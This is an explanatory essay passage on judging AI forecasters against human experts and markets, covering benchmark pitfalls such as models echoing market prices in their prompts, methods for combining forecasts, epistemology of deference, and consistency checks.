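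Halawi's test was informal, and a commenter wanted someone else to check it. Still, the bot trailed by 0.054, thirty times its original lead. The claim was premature, though progress was much faster than sceptics expected. Phan and colleagues had quoted the forecaster Nate Silver, who thought superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

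Other claims from that period relied on generous rules. FutureSearch describes a 2024 study of only 31 questions that treated two groups as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, would have counted as equally good. In another study, the AI forecast later than the humans did, and only Google's date filter was used to hide the news published in between.

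How good an AI forecaster looks also depends on which humans it is compared with. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested AI models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. A developer could have advertised its model as "better than humans" by reporting only the comparison with the crowd.

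### Repeating the price

For its market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. An AI can therefore do well by copying that price, which reflects other people's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

A high correlation does not prove copying, because half of these markets have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the price on those. But 0.994 is still high, since only nine of the 531 sets of forecasts on the benchmark had a correlation above 0.99.

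That count comes from a forum analysis by a pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, who asked what score an entrant would get by submitting the price unchanged. On market questions, the benchmark measures each forecaster against the price on the day forecasts were due, and then converts the result to the index on which 100 is perfect. These were the scores in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index, market questions only |
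|---|---|
| Cassi's AI system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who repeats the price they saw | 70.9 |
| The institute's test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The institute's test models, without the price | 51.5 |

The institute's own test models did little better than guessing without the market price. Seeing the price raised their scores to a respectable level, but they would have done better by copying it. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price would have. Alur and colleagues noticed that the best AI system in the original ForecastBench study would also have done better by copying. It scored 0.109 on the market questions, where lower is better, while the prices in its prompt would have scored 0.096.

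Scores on this index are comparable only if they are from the same day. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder, although they had not changed any forecasts. Comparing an AI's August score with the humans' April score would have made the AI look worse than it was.

Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries was better or worse than the market price. With so many tests, some entries will look good by luck. A forecaster exactly as good as the price has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better in a two-sided test at the 5% level, so about 13 of 527 such forecasters would appear better by luck.

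To deal with this, Dominus controlled the false discovery rate, which is the share of announced results that one should expect to be false. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

0.05 × k / 527.

The researcher finds the last position at which the p-value is below this limit, and reports that result and all those ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported results should then be false. The limit is very strict if few entries do well. A single result would need a p-value below 0.000095, but 0.004 would be enough if at least 43 entries did that well.

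By this standard, 442 of the 527 entries were significantly worse than the price, and none were significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to being significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues for taking these two p-values at face value, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out in July because it had come top on market questions. The August analysis used largely the same questions, so the luck that helped Cassi come top also lowers its p-value. A weakness of the superforecasters' result is that only 57 of their market questions had closed.

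The test also put every entrant at a slight disadvantage, because it compared them with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the ten-day-old price in their prompts. On the questions where Dominus had both prices, the newer one scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant who copied the older price would trail by 0.0076, and over enough questions would count as significantly worse than the market. So the 442 entries were not all worse than the price they had been given.

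The superforecasters also saw the market price, so it did not give the AI systems an unfair advantage. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." The tie between the AI systems and the superforecasters on these questions therefore partly measures how well each side used the price.

### When an AI reads the experts

The Financial Times found a similar tie in July 2026, when it compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment described the comparison as a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to stop leakage. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations suggest why. Before the April 2026 meeting, it said it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market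 was wrong.

Good Judgment also says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The Fed cut rates. But this is one meeting, chosen by a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, and a 92% forecast would have scored only 0.0064 Brier points worse than a 100% forecast. The Fed usually decides on rates eight times a year, so even the full test had few outcomes, and the AI's reliance on market trackers is more informative than the scores.

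An AI can depend on an intelligence agency in the same way. If newspapers regularly pick up the agency's warnings and report that "officials fear a coup", an AI that reads those reports will tend to raise its own forecast, and over the years its track record could come to match the agency's. The AI's agreement with the agency would add no evidence, like the disciple's agreement in Goldman's example. If the government then closed the agency to save money, the AI would lose the source of its accuracy.

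The bots in the Metaculus matches could not see the professionals' forecasts, which guarded against direct copying, but they may have read other people's forecasts of the same events.

### Does the AI add anything?

An overseer can test for added value by combining the two sources and checking whether the combination forecasts better than the experts alone. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

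combined forecast = (1 − w) × experts' forecast + w × AI's forecast.

Let E be the experts' Brier score, A the AI's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. Expanding the square gives the combined score for any weight w:

E − w(E − A + D) + w²D.

This is lowest when

w = 1/2 + (E − A) / (2D),

and the combined score is then E − w²D. If the formula gives a weight of zero or less, the overseer should ignore the AI. The AI therefore adds something whenever it trails the experts by less than D. Here are four imaginary AI systems, alongside experts who score 0.110:

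| AI system | AI's score | Typical difference from experts | Best weight for the AI | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts | 0.110 | none | any | 0.110 |
| Copies them with random errors | 0.120 | 10 points | 0% | 0.110 |
| Equally good but different | 0.110 | 20 points | 50% | 0.100 |
| Worse but different | 0.130 | 20 points | 25% | 0.1075 |

The copier looks better than the system in the last row, but only that system improves on the experts. A leaderboard would rank the copier higher, which is the wrong order for an overseer who plans to keep the agency and is deciding whether to buy the AI as well.

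Alur and colleagues ran this test on their 1,610 harder questions. The market scored 0.111 and the AIA system 0.126, which is clearly worse. Yet the best combination gave the AI about a third of the weight (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106. The formula above gives the same combined score if the AI's forecasts typically differed from the market's by about 21 points. On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, the AI alone scored 0.075, the combination 0.079 and the market alone 0.097. The AI did best there probably because it had already taken account of the market price, which was in its prompt.

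If the overseer picks the weight that scores best on questions whose outcomes are known, adding the AI's forecast can't worsen the score on those questions, so the combination has to be tested on others. Alur and colleagues left out each question in turn, chose the weight from the rest, and then scored the combination on the question they had left out. Their 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. Leakage is a bigger worry, because an AI that has already seen the answer appears to have noticed something that the market's traders missed. The test is much more convincing when the AI and the traders both forecast live, before the outcome is known.

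Paleka and colleagues propose a variant for cases where the AI is likely to see the human forecasts anyway. The tester shows the AI the crowd's forecast and scores only how much the AI improves on it. With an agency, this would mean showing the AI each of the agency's forecasts, such as the 70%, and checking whether the AI's revised forecasts beat the agency's over many questions.

When the AI answers 20% to the coup question, it is evidently not copying the agency's 70%. But if it built most of its track record by staying close to the agency's forecasts, we can learn little from that record about how often it is right when it disagrees with the agency by 50 points.

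## Whom should one believe when the AI and the experts disagree on one question?

Even if an AI forecasts slightly better than the agency on average, the overseer still has to decide about one country on one morning, with the agency at 70% and the AI at 20%. Let r be the true probability of the coup, meaning the probability that someone would give who had all the evidence available that day and used it perfectly. The agency's expected Brier score exceeds the AI's by

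(0.7 − r)² − (0.2 − r)² = 0.45 − r.

The AI's forecast is therefore better if r is below 45%, and the agency's is better if r is above 45%. The AI has an expected lead of 0.15 if r is 30%, and the agency has the same lead if r is 60%.

The overseer cannot tell from the AI's better average score whether the true probability is above or below 45%. The AI could have outscored the experts on exchange rates and elections and still be very bad at forecasting coups.

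### The questions on which they disagreed

Questions on which two sources give the same probability add nothing to the gap between their scores. Suppose the AI and the agency have both answered 400 questions, with identical forecasts on 360, and the AI leads by an average of 0.015 per question. Its whole lead comes from the 40 questions on which they disagreed, so its average lead on those is 0.15.

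For simplicity, suppose that all 40 disagreements looked like the coup, with the agency at 70% and the AI at 20%. By the formula above, a lead of 0.15 means that 30% of these events happened, or 12 of the 40. So when the agency gives 70% and the AI gives 20%, the overseer can expect the event to happen about 30% of the time, which matches neither forecast.

That estimate depends on only 40 outcomes, even though the full record is larger. With a flat prior, there is about a 97% chance that the long-run frequency is below 45%. If the record had only 100 questions, and 3 of 10 disputed events had happened, the leads would be the same but the chance would fall to 81%. A prior based on earlier contests, most of which ended near a tie, would lower both figures.

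Real disagreements vary in size, so an overseer would have to group similar ones. It makes sense to separate cases where the agency's estimate was higher from those where the AI's was, because an AI could be good at recognising false alarms but bad at noticing the coups that an agency misses.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, examined a real disagreement set. They compared ten AI models with the prices of 150 markets on Kalshi, at five points in each market's life. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 7% worse than the market. It differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 cases, and they reported how often it was the closer of the two in these groups:

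| Market price | Cases | AI closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 68 | 81% |
| 10 to 20 points from 50% | 52 | 65% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 20% |

So when the market was unsure, the AI was usually right in a dispute, even though it was worse on average. In the last row, the market was wrong 20% of the time, while a well-calibrated market with prices that extreme would be wrong less than 10% of the time. The AI's dissent was a sign that the price was too extreme, but anyone who adopted the AI's number would have done badly.

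These figures are rough, because one market could supply up to five cases and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The study was also a backtest that relied on date-filtered web search. On politics, the model's score was 38% higher (worse) than the market's, so an overseer should hesitate to apply the first row to a question about a coup.

### What if the experts have private evidence?

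An agency may disagree with an AI because it interprets the same news differently, or because it has an informant in the presidential guard. An average over all the questions on which they disagree mixes these two cases. The overseer can't see whether the agency has an informant, but the agency could state with each forecast, before anyone knows the outcome, whether it relied on secret evidence.

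Suppose the agency relied on an informant for 10 of the 40 disputed questions. Six of those 10 events happened, as did six of the other 30. The AI leads by 0.25 on the 30 disputes about public evidence and trails by 0.15 on the 10 that involved an informant. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, provided the overseer chose this one division in advance. If the agency's 70% forecast relies on an informant, the relevant frequency of events is 60% instead of 30%, though with ten cases its standard error is about 15 points.

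Such a split is likely with coups, because an AI that reads the news might give 20% whether or not a secret plot exists. In that case its forecast, like the agreement of Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, is hardly evidence. A low forecast from the AI would count for much more on a question about next month's inflation, because the relevant facts are mostly public.

The agency will be tempted to claim secret evidence every time, because the claim makes the overseer more likely to trust it. But if it makes the claim too freely, its record on the questions where it claims secret evidence should get worse.

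An overseer can also look for hidden knowledge without relying on the agency's word. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test of whether experts have useful information that an algorithm lacks. The test compares cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart and checks whether the experts' different judgements about them match the outcomes. It gave strong evidence that emergency physicians used information missing from a standard risk score when they decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The paper argues that experts can therefore be worth keeping even where the algorithm easily outperforms them.

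To judge the coup forecast, the overseer could look at all the questions to which the AI gave 20%. Suppose the agency gave 70% on 40 of them, and 12 of those events happened, while on another 40 the agency also gave 20%, and 5 happened. If the agency knew nothing that the AI didn't, a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time. So although the agency is the worse forecaster in this example, its 70% probably adds information. The overseer should therefore settle on something like 30% rather than the AI's 20%.

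### Choosing, averaging and weighting

The overseer could follow the source with the better record, average the two probabilities, or weight them by the sources' records. There are two common ways to take the average. If one source gives 70% and the other 20%, the plain average is 45%. Averaging the log-odds instead, which are 0.85 and −1.39, gives −0.27, which converts back to about 43%.

These are the average Brier scores each policy would have received on the 40 disputed questions. The weight in the last row comes from the same 40 outcomes, which makes that row's score look slightly better than it should.

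| Policy | Forecast | All 40 | 30 public | 10 secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the agency | 70% | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Follow the AI | 20% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Plain average | 45% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Log-odds average | 43% | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Weight by record | 30% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Averaging is the cautious choice. It never scores worse than both sources, and it protects an overseer who doesn't know which kind of question the coup is. On a single question, the plain average beats both sources if r is between 32.5% and 57.5%. Over many questions, it beats both if the gap between their scores is less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. Here that threshold is 0.125 (half of 0.25) and the AI leads by 0.15, so following the AI does slightly better than averaging.

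The earlier formula for blending an AI's forecasts with experts' gives the weight in the last row. The AI leads by 0.15 here and the average squared difference is 0.25, so its weight is

0.5 + 0.15 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.8.

Moving four fifths of the way from 70% to 20% gives 30%, the frequency in the record. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) distinguishes an AI's "replacement advantage", the amount by which it beats the existing forecast, from its "combination value", the improvement from blending the two. The AI should get weight only if its forecasts are lower than the experts' when theirs are too high and higher when theirs are too low, however large the disagreements are.

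Tiwari and colleagues tested four fairly small language models, without web search, on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. The models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 in those with the most, perhaps because a large crowd has already found most of what a model could add. The forecasts were made retrospectively, so some information about the outcomes may have leaked into them. The improvement was about as large on a later set of 1,173 questions, but its confidence interval included zero.

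### When averaging fails

Averaging can fail when one source is much better than the other. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.176 for a prediction market and 0.219 for the average of four AI models. An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend that gave the models a fifth of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. Judging by these scores, the models typically differed from the market by about 18 percentage points. Giving the models some weight can help only if the average squared difference between the two forecasts is larger than the gap between their Brier scores. Here the squared difference was about 0.03 (0.18²) and the gap was about 0.04, so the models' best weight was zero.

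One source may also have all the information that the other has. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) looked for the best blend of a prediction market and a combined forecast from flu models, using 16 weekly markets on hospital admissions. The best blend gave the market no weight. Similarly, the AI's forecast might add nothing to the agency's if the agency's analysts read the same news as the AI and also have informants. But extra information helps only if the analysts use it well, and those who overrate secret material could be less accurate than an AI that never saw it.

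Averaging can't remove errors that both sources share. If r is really 5%, both forecasts are too high and so is anything between them. Shared errors are a realistic worry because language models learn from what people write. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between language models' biases on different kinds of question and those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release. It compared only five kinds of question, so the true correlation could be much lower. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studied teams of AI models on 113 questions and found that the best teams combined individually accurate forecasters whose errors differed.

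The average can even be on the wrong side of both forecasts. Suppose coups of this kind have a base rate of 5%, and that the AI and the agency each started there and found completely independent evidence. Both have then found reasons to raise their forecast. To combine independent evidence, multiply the two odds and divide by the odds of the shared starting point:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 11,

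which is a probability of about 92%. If they had started at 50% instead, the same formula would give 37%. If the agency already had all the AI's evidence and used it well, the answer would be 70%. The AI and the agency surely share a good deal of evidence, so 92% is much too high as a practical answer. But it shows that an average of 43% or 45% carries assumptions too, even though it looks neutral.

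### Asking for more evidence

When the embassy can wait a day, the overseer can ask why the two sources differ. Alur and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using the ten forecasts their system made for each question. The plain average of the ten scored 0.1140, where lower is better. When another model selected the forecast it rated best, the score was worse, at 0.1191. When that model searched for evidence on the disputed points and replaced the average only when it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125. The improvement is small, but copies of one AI can give each other much less new information than an AI and an agency can.

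In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga describes how to use an adviser who lacks some of your evidence. In one example, a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what the forecaster would believe if told about the seeding, rather than adopt the 5% or ignore the forecaster. Elga calls this treating someone as a "guru", as distinct from treating them as an "expert", which means adopting their actual probability.

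An overseer would usually have to guess what a human outsider would think after seeing the secret evidence, but a government could run a copy of the AI on a classified network and find out. If the copy's estimate rises from 20% to 65% after it reads the informant's reports, the dispute was mostly about information. If the estimate stays near 20%, the dispute is about how to interpret the evidence, and the AI's record on public disagreements becomes more relevant. The copy might overrate secret reports, so it would need its own scored record.

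### Why is the better source better?

Whether a lead is likely to hold on a new question depends on what caused it. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three possible causes with an example in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

- Information: a forecaster who sees the first toss answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary because the chances really do.
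- Bias: a forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 60% or 0%. The average is 30%, which is above the true 25%.
- Noise: a forecaster who sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss also answers 50% or 0%. The average is correct, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

Their model represents everything relevant to an event as a hidden total, scaled to a variance of 1. The event happens if the total is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect reading of this total. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average total. Information is the covariance between the reading and the total, which can be at most 1. Noise is the rest of the reading's variance.

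Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 30 days before each question closed:

| | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

In the model, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. So consistency helped them more than noticing clues that others missed.

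The three causes of the AI's lead have different implications for the coup forecast. If the agency trails the AI because its forecasts are noisy, its 70% might have been 50% with a different analyst on duty. The overseer could ask several analysts separately and average their answers, which might eliminate the AI's lead. If the agency trails because it always overstates the risk, the overseer should lower the 70% by the usual amount. A lead that comes from better information is the least likely to carry over to this question, since an AI with better information on most subjects may have worse information than the agency on this one.

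Nobody can identify the cause from the 70% alone. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias on a single event "difficult, arguably impossible", so the overseer needs forecasts of many events. Some noise is easy to find. If ten runs of the AI on the coup question range from 10% to 45%, its 20% depended partly on which run the overseer saw. The model assumes that a forecaster has the same average level of information on every question. This is a poor assumption for an agency with informants in only some countries, which is another reason to analyse those questions separately.

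A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out information. Averaging estimates of 70% and 20% is therefore sensible if the two sources differ by accident, but if they differ because one of them knows about a plot, averaging dilutes the most valuable evidence the overseer has.

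AI systems can also get good scores in different ways. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules. The version trained on Brier scores improved mainly by using more information, while noise reduction contributed more to the version trained on logarithmic scores.

### Equal weight and deference

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler kind of disagreement, between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On the "equal weight view", which Elga defends and David Christensen has shown sympathy for, each peer should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own.

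Elga argues for this with the example of a horse race. You and an equally good judge watch the finish, and you think horse A won while your friend thinks horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you would have some evidence that you are the better judge. That is absurd, because all you did was disagree. An overseer can make the same mistake in the agency's favor by siding with the agency each time and remembering each dispute as another error by the AI. The agency's reputation will then improve before any outcome is known.

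In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly rejects equal weight and defends a "Total Evidence View", on which a reasonable response to disagreement depends on what the original evidence supports as well as on who believes what. If one juror has read the evidence correctly and another has not, they needn't both move to the middle. But Kelly accepts splitting the difference when two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees and there is nothing else to go on.

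The overseer's situation is much closer to the thermometer case than to the jury case, because they can't see the reasoning and so can't use Kelly's objection to favour whichever side has reasoned better. The AI and the agency are not peers in Elga's or Kelly's sense, since they have different evidence and probably different reliability. Giving them equal weight is a reasonable starting point for an overseer who knows nothing about either, but not once a set of their disagreements has been scored.

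In her theory of authority, Linda Zagzebski argues for more deference. If someone is more likely than you to form a true belief on some matter, their belief should replace your own reasons, not just be added to them, because adding your reasons back in would tend to make the judgement worse. A patient should still stop deferring to a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems can count as epistemic authorities. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reply that an AI cannot have genuine expertise, though a person who has properly made the AI's abilities part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" expert with it.

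This dispute matters less than it seems to for a single probability, because people rightly rely on thermometers, which aren't experts either. Zagzebski's principle also can't settle which of two contradictory authorities to believe. It is still useful as a warning that overseers should keep their own hunch about the country out of the calculation unless that hunch has a record of improving forecasts.

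*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes a similar position without requiring a single authority. Lewis argues that people should pay scarcely any attention to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should follow an idealised consensus of experts. The coup question has no such consensus, but the essay also draws a practical distinction between someone's credence "by my lights" and their credence "all things considered", which allows for other people's opinions. Someone whose credence is 80% by their own lights and 60% all things considered should usually report the 80%, because this helps others to combine opinions without counting the same one twice.

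The AI's 20% may already reflect press reports of the agency's warnings. If it does, averaging it with the agency's 70% counts the agency's opinion twice. The overseer should collect both forecasts before either source learns of the other's. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing their models the existing forecast cut the benefit of combining it with the models' forecasts by about half.

### Does the agency's position reward being right?

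Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* opposes this kind of modesty. It argues that an outsider can sometimes know better than an institution, and that one should ask whether anyone inside gains by being right. Stock prices are hard to beat because many people profit from correcting them, whereas a central banker may gain little from choosing a better policy.

Yudkowsky's main example in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty* is the Bank of Japan. He read economics blogs, decided which economists to trust, and concluded that the bank was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. The bank changed course in 2013. Yudkowsky reports that real economic growth of 2.3% followed immediately, after a trend of falling output.

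Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official data. Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the fall in the Great Recession, and Barnett found no significant change in the trend afterwards. The economist Scott Sumner, whose views Yudkowsky had relied on, replied that other evidence, such as unemployment and share prices, still suggested the policy had helped. So Yudkowsky may have been right about the bank, but the episode is not the clear confirmation that the book presents.

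Whatever happens, someone can use the same method to tell a convincing story afterwards about why the agency got it wrong. Its 70% would be too high if it feared an inquiry after a missed coup. The figure would be too low if its analysts hedged towards 50% for fear of looking foolish, or if the government was friendly with the regime and did not want to hear about plots.

Satopää and colleagues are more careful with this kind of explanation. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters were more biased than ordinary teams, apparently because they moved their forecasts to 0% too early. The researchers suggest that the wish to finish first encouraged this gamble, but say they cannot be sure.

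The overseer can test an explanation based on incentives by writing down its prediction first. If fear of an inquiry makes agencies over-warn, events that they put at 70% should happen less than 70% of the time. The American reports that Stastny and Lehner scored fit this prediction. But the Canadian analysts were underconfident, though their agency presumably also wanted to avoid missing a coup. The overseer therefore needs the agency's own record to know whether to move its 70% up or down. Good evidence that the agency over-warns would be a reason to lower the 70%, perhaps to 50%, but would not by itself support the AI's 20%.

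## How can conclusions be tested when no outcome will settle them?

The coup question will have an answer within six months, but other questions that governments put to their analysts may never get one. A government might ask whether the president would have survived if donors had cut off aid last year, whether the general across the border intends to invade or only wants people to think so, or whether the country will still be a single country in thirty years. An AI and an agency can disagree about any of these questions, and neither can build a track record on them in time to help.

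The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the risk of disasters. In September their median forecast gave a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier said 2%. Waiting until 2050 would hardly settle this disagreement. Both forecasts imply that there will probably be no catastrophe, and in that case the experts' Brier score will be better by only 0.06² − 0.02² = 0.0032.

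None of the substitutes for an outcome is nearly as good as an outcome, but some cost very little.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Some rules of probability hold whatever happens. P(A) + P(not A) must equal 1, and P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A). If an AI assigns a 20% probability to a coup and 25% to a coup followed by the president's exile, it has made a mistake, and the overseer can know this without waiting for the outcome.

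Other violations take a little arithmetic to find. Suppose the AI answers three questions in separate sessions:

- A coup happens within six months: 20%.
- The first coup comes in months one to three: 12%.
- The first coup comes in months four to six: 14%.

The last two add up to 26%, but together they are the same event as the first. If each probability is the AI's price for a bet that pays $1, someone could sell it the two shorter bets for 26 cents and buy the six-month bet from it for 20 cents. They keep 6 cents whether or not a coup happens, because if one does, the $1 they collect covers the $1 they owe. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey all the rules, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

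The gap also sets a minimum for the AI's error. Making the three forecasts consistent requires changing at least one of them by 2 points or more (22%, 10% and 12% would be consistent). The true probabilities are consistent, so at least one of the AI's forecasts must be off by 2 points or more. The overseer can't tell which one, and the real error could be much larger.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems for consistency when people can't mark their judgements. They tested GPT-4 on questions about future years. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. Rewording a question moved the answer by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Its answers to conditional questions badly violated Bayes' rule 58.8% of the time. It also forecast sports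 records that got worse in later years.

An inconsistent source can still be the better one. Fluri and his colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on positions where turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions, doing so changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A consistent source can also be badly wrong, as when an agency gives 70% to a coup and 30% to no coup and the true chance of a coup is 15%. An AI that gives 20% and 76% is inconsistent, because the two don't add up to 100%, but its estimate is much closer to the true chance.

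So inconsistency proves there is an error somewhere, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Even so, more consistent models might tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on a range of language models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. These are some of the correlations; a positive number means that less consistent models tended to forecast worse.

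| Check | Rule | Forecasting-site questions | Questions from news stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check is harder to pass by accident, which may be why it was the most informative. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the first three checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%. Models of the time often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the forecasting-site questions. Failing meant being about as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

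However, making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a small model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with each other. The forecaster improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on real outcomes. They acknowledge that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models are better at both. Consistency is therefore a weak guide for choosing between an AI and an agency, which differ in much more than general ability. It will become a weaker guide if developers train their models to pass the checks, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which training did improve coherence.

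By 2026 the better models rarely made the most basic errors. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never broke the conjunction rule in English, and the other two broke it 5% and 10% of the time. All five did much worse on dose-response questions, where the probability should keep moving in one direction as some quantity increases, and got 28% to 33% of them the wrong way round. De Neufville wrote in August that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, which is nearly true of the best ones.

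*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures coherence most thoroughly. Fifteen models saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and were asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. In one case a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, so at least one of the three numbers was off by at least 1.1 points. On average, this minimum error was 0.2 points for the most coherent model and 20 points for the least. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models' rankings on coherence and accuracy correlated at 0.91.

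Their method also works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. When they asked the most coherent model about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, its minimum error rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 points, more than three times the figure for the next day.

The results also depend on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost vanished, so an overseer trying to catch it should ask them in separate sessions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) took probabilities from the same model in two ways. The model's answers violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the testers used its probabilities for the first piece of text in its reply, and by 0.122 when it wrote its probability out. An agency is harder to examine this way, because analysts talk to one another and will make their answers consistent once they notice that the questions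 are related.

A catastrophe caused by AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Both sets of estimates meet this condition. The AI models' estimates were 6% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 8.5% for one from any cause, while the experts' were 2% and 4.2%. This check therefore can't settle which estimates are better.

### Short-term questions that bear on the long-term one

Suppose the agency estimates a 70% chance that the general intends to invade, and the AI estimates 20%. Nobody can check his intention to score these estimates, but if he does intend to invade, he will probably call up his reservists before March. The overseer can therefore ask both sources how likely that call-up is.

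How much this test can show depends on the strength of the link. Let H be the claim that he intends to invade and Q the call-up. Each source's forecast for Q should be

P(Q) = P(H) × P(Q given H) + P(not H) × P(Q given not H).

If both sources accept the same two conditional probabilities, subtracting one forecast from the other gives

gap on Q = gap on H × [P(Q given H) − P(Q given not H)].

Suppose a general who intends to invade has a 60% chance of calling up reservists, and one who doesn't has a 30% chance, since armies also call them up for exercises. The agency should then put the chance of a call-up at 51% and the AI should put it at 36%, so their 50-point dispute about the general's intentions shrinks to 15 points. The number of questions needed to separate two forecasters grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so with links this weak the overseer would need about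 eleven times as many disputes as if it could check intentions directly. On AI catastrophe, a link of the same strength would shrink the 4-point dispute to 1.2 points.

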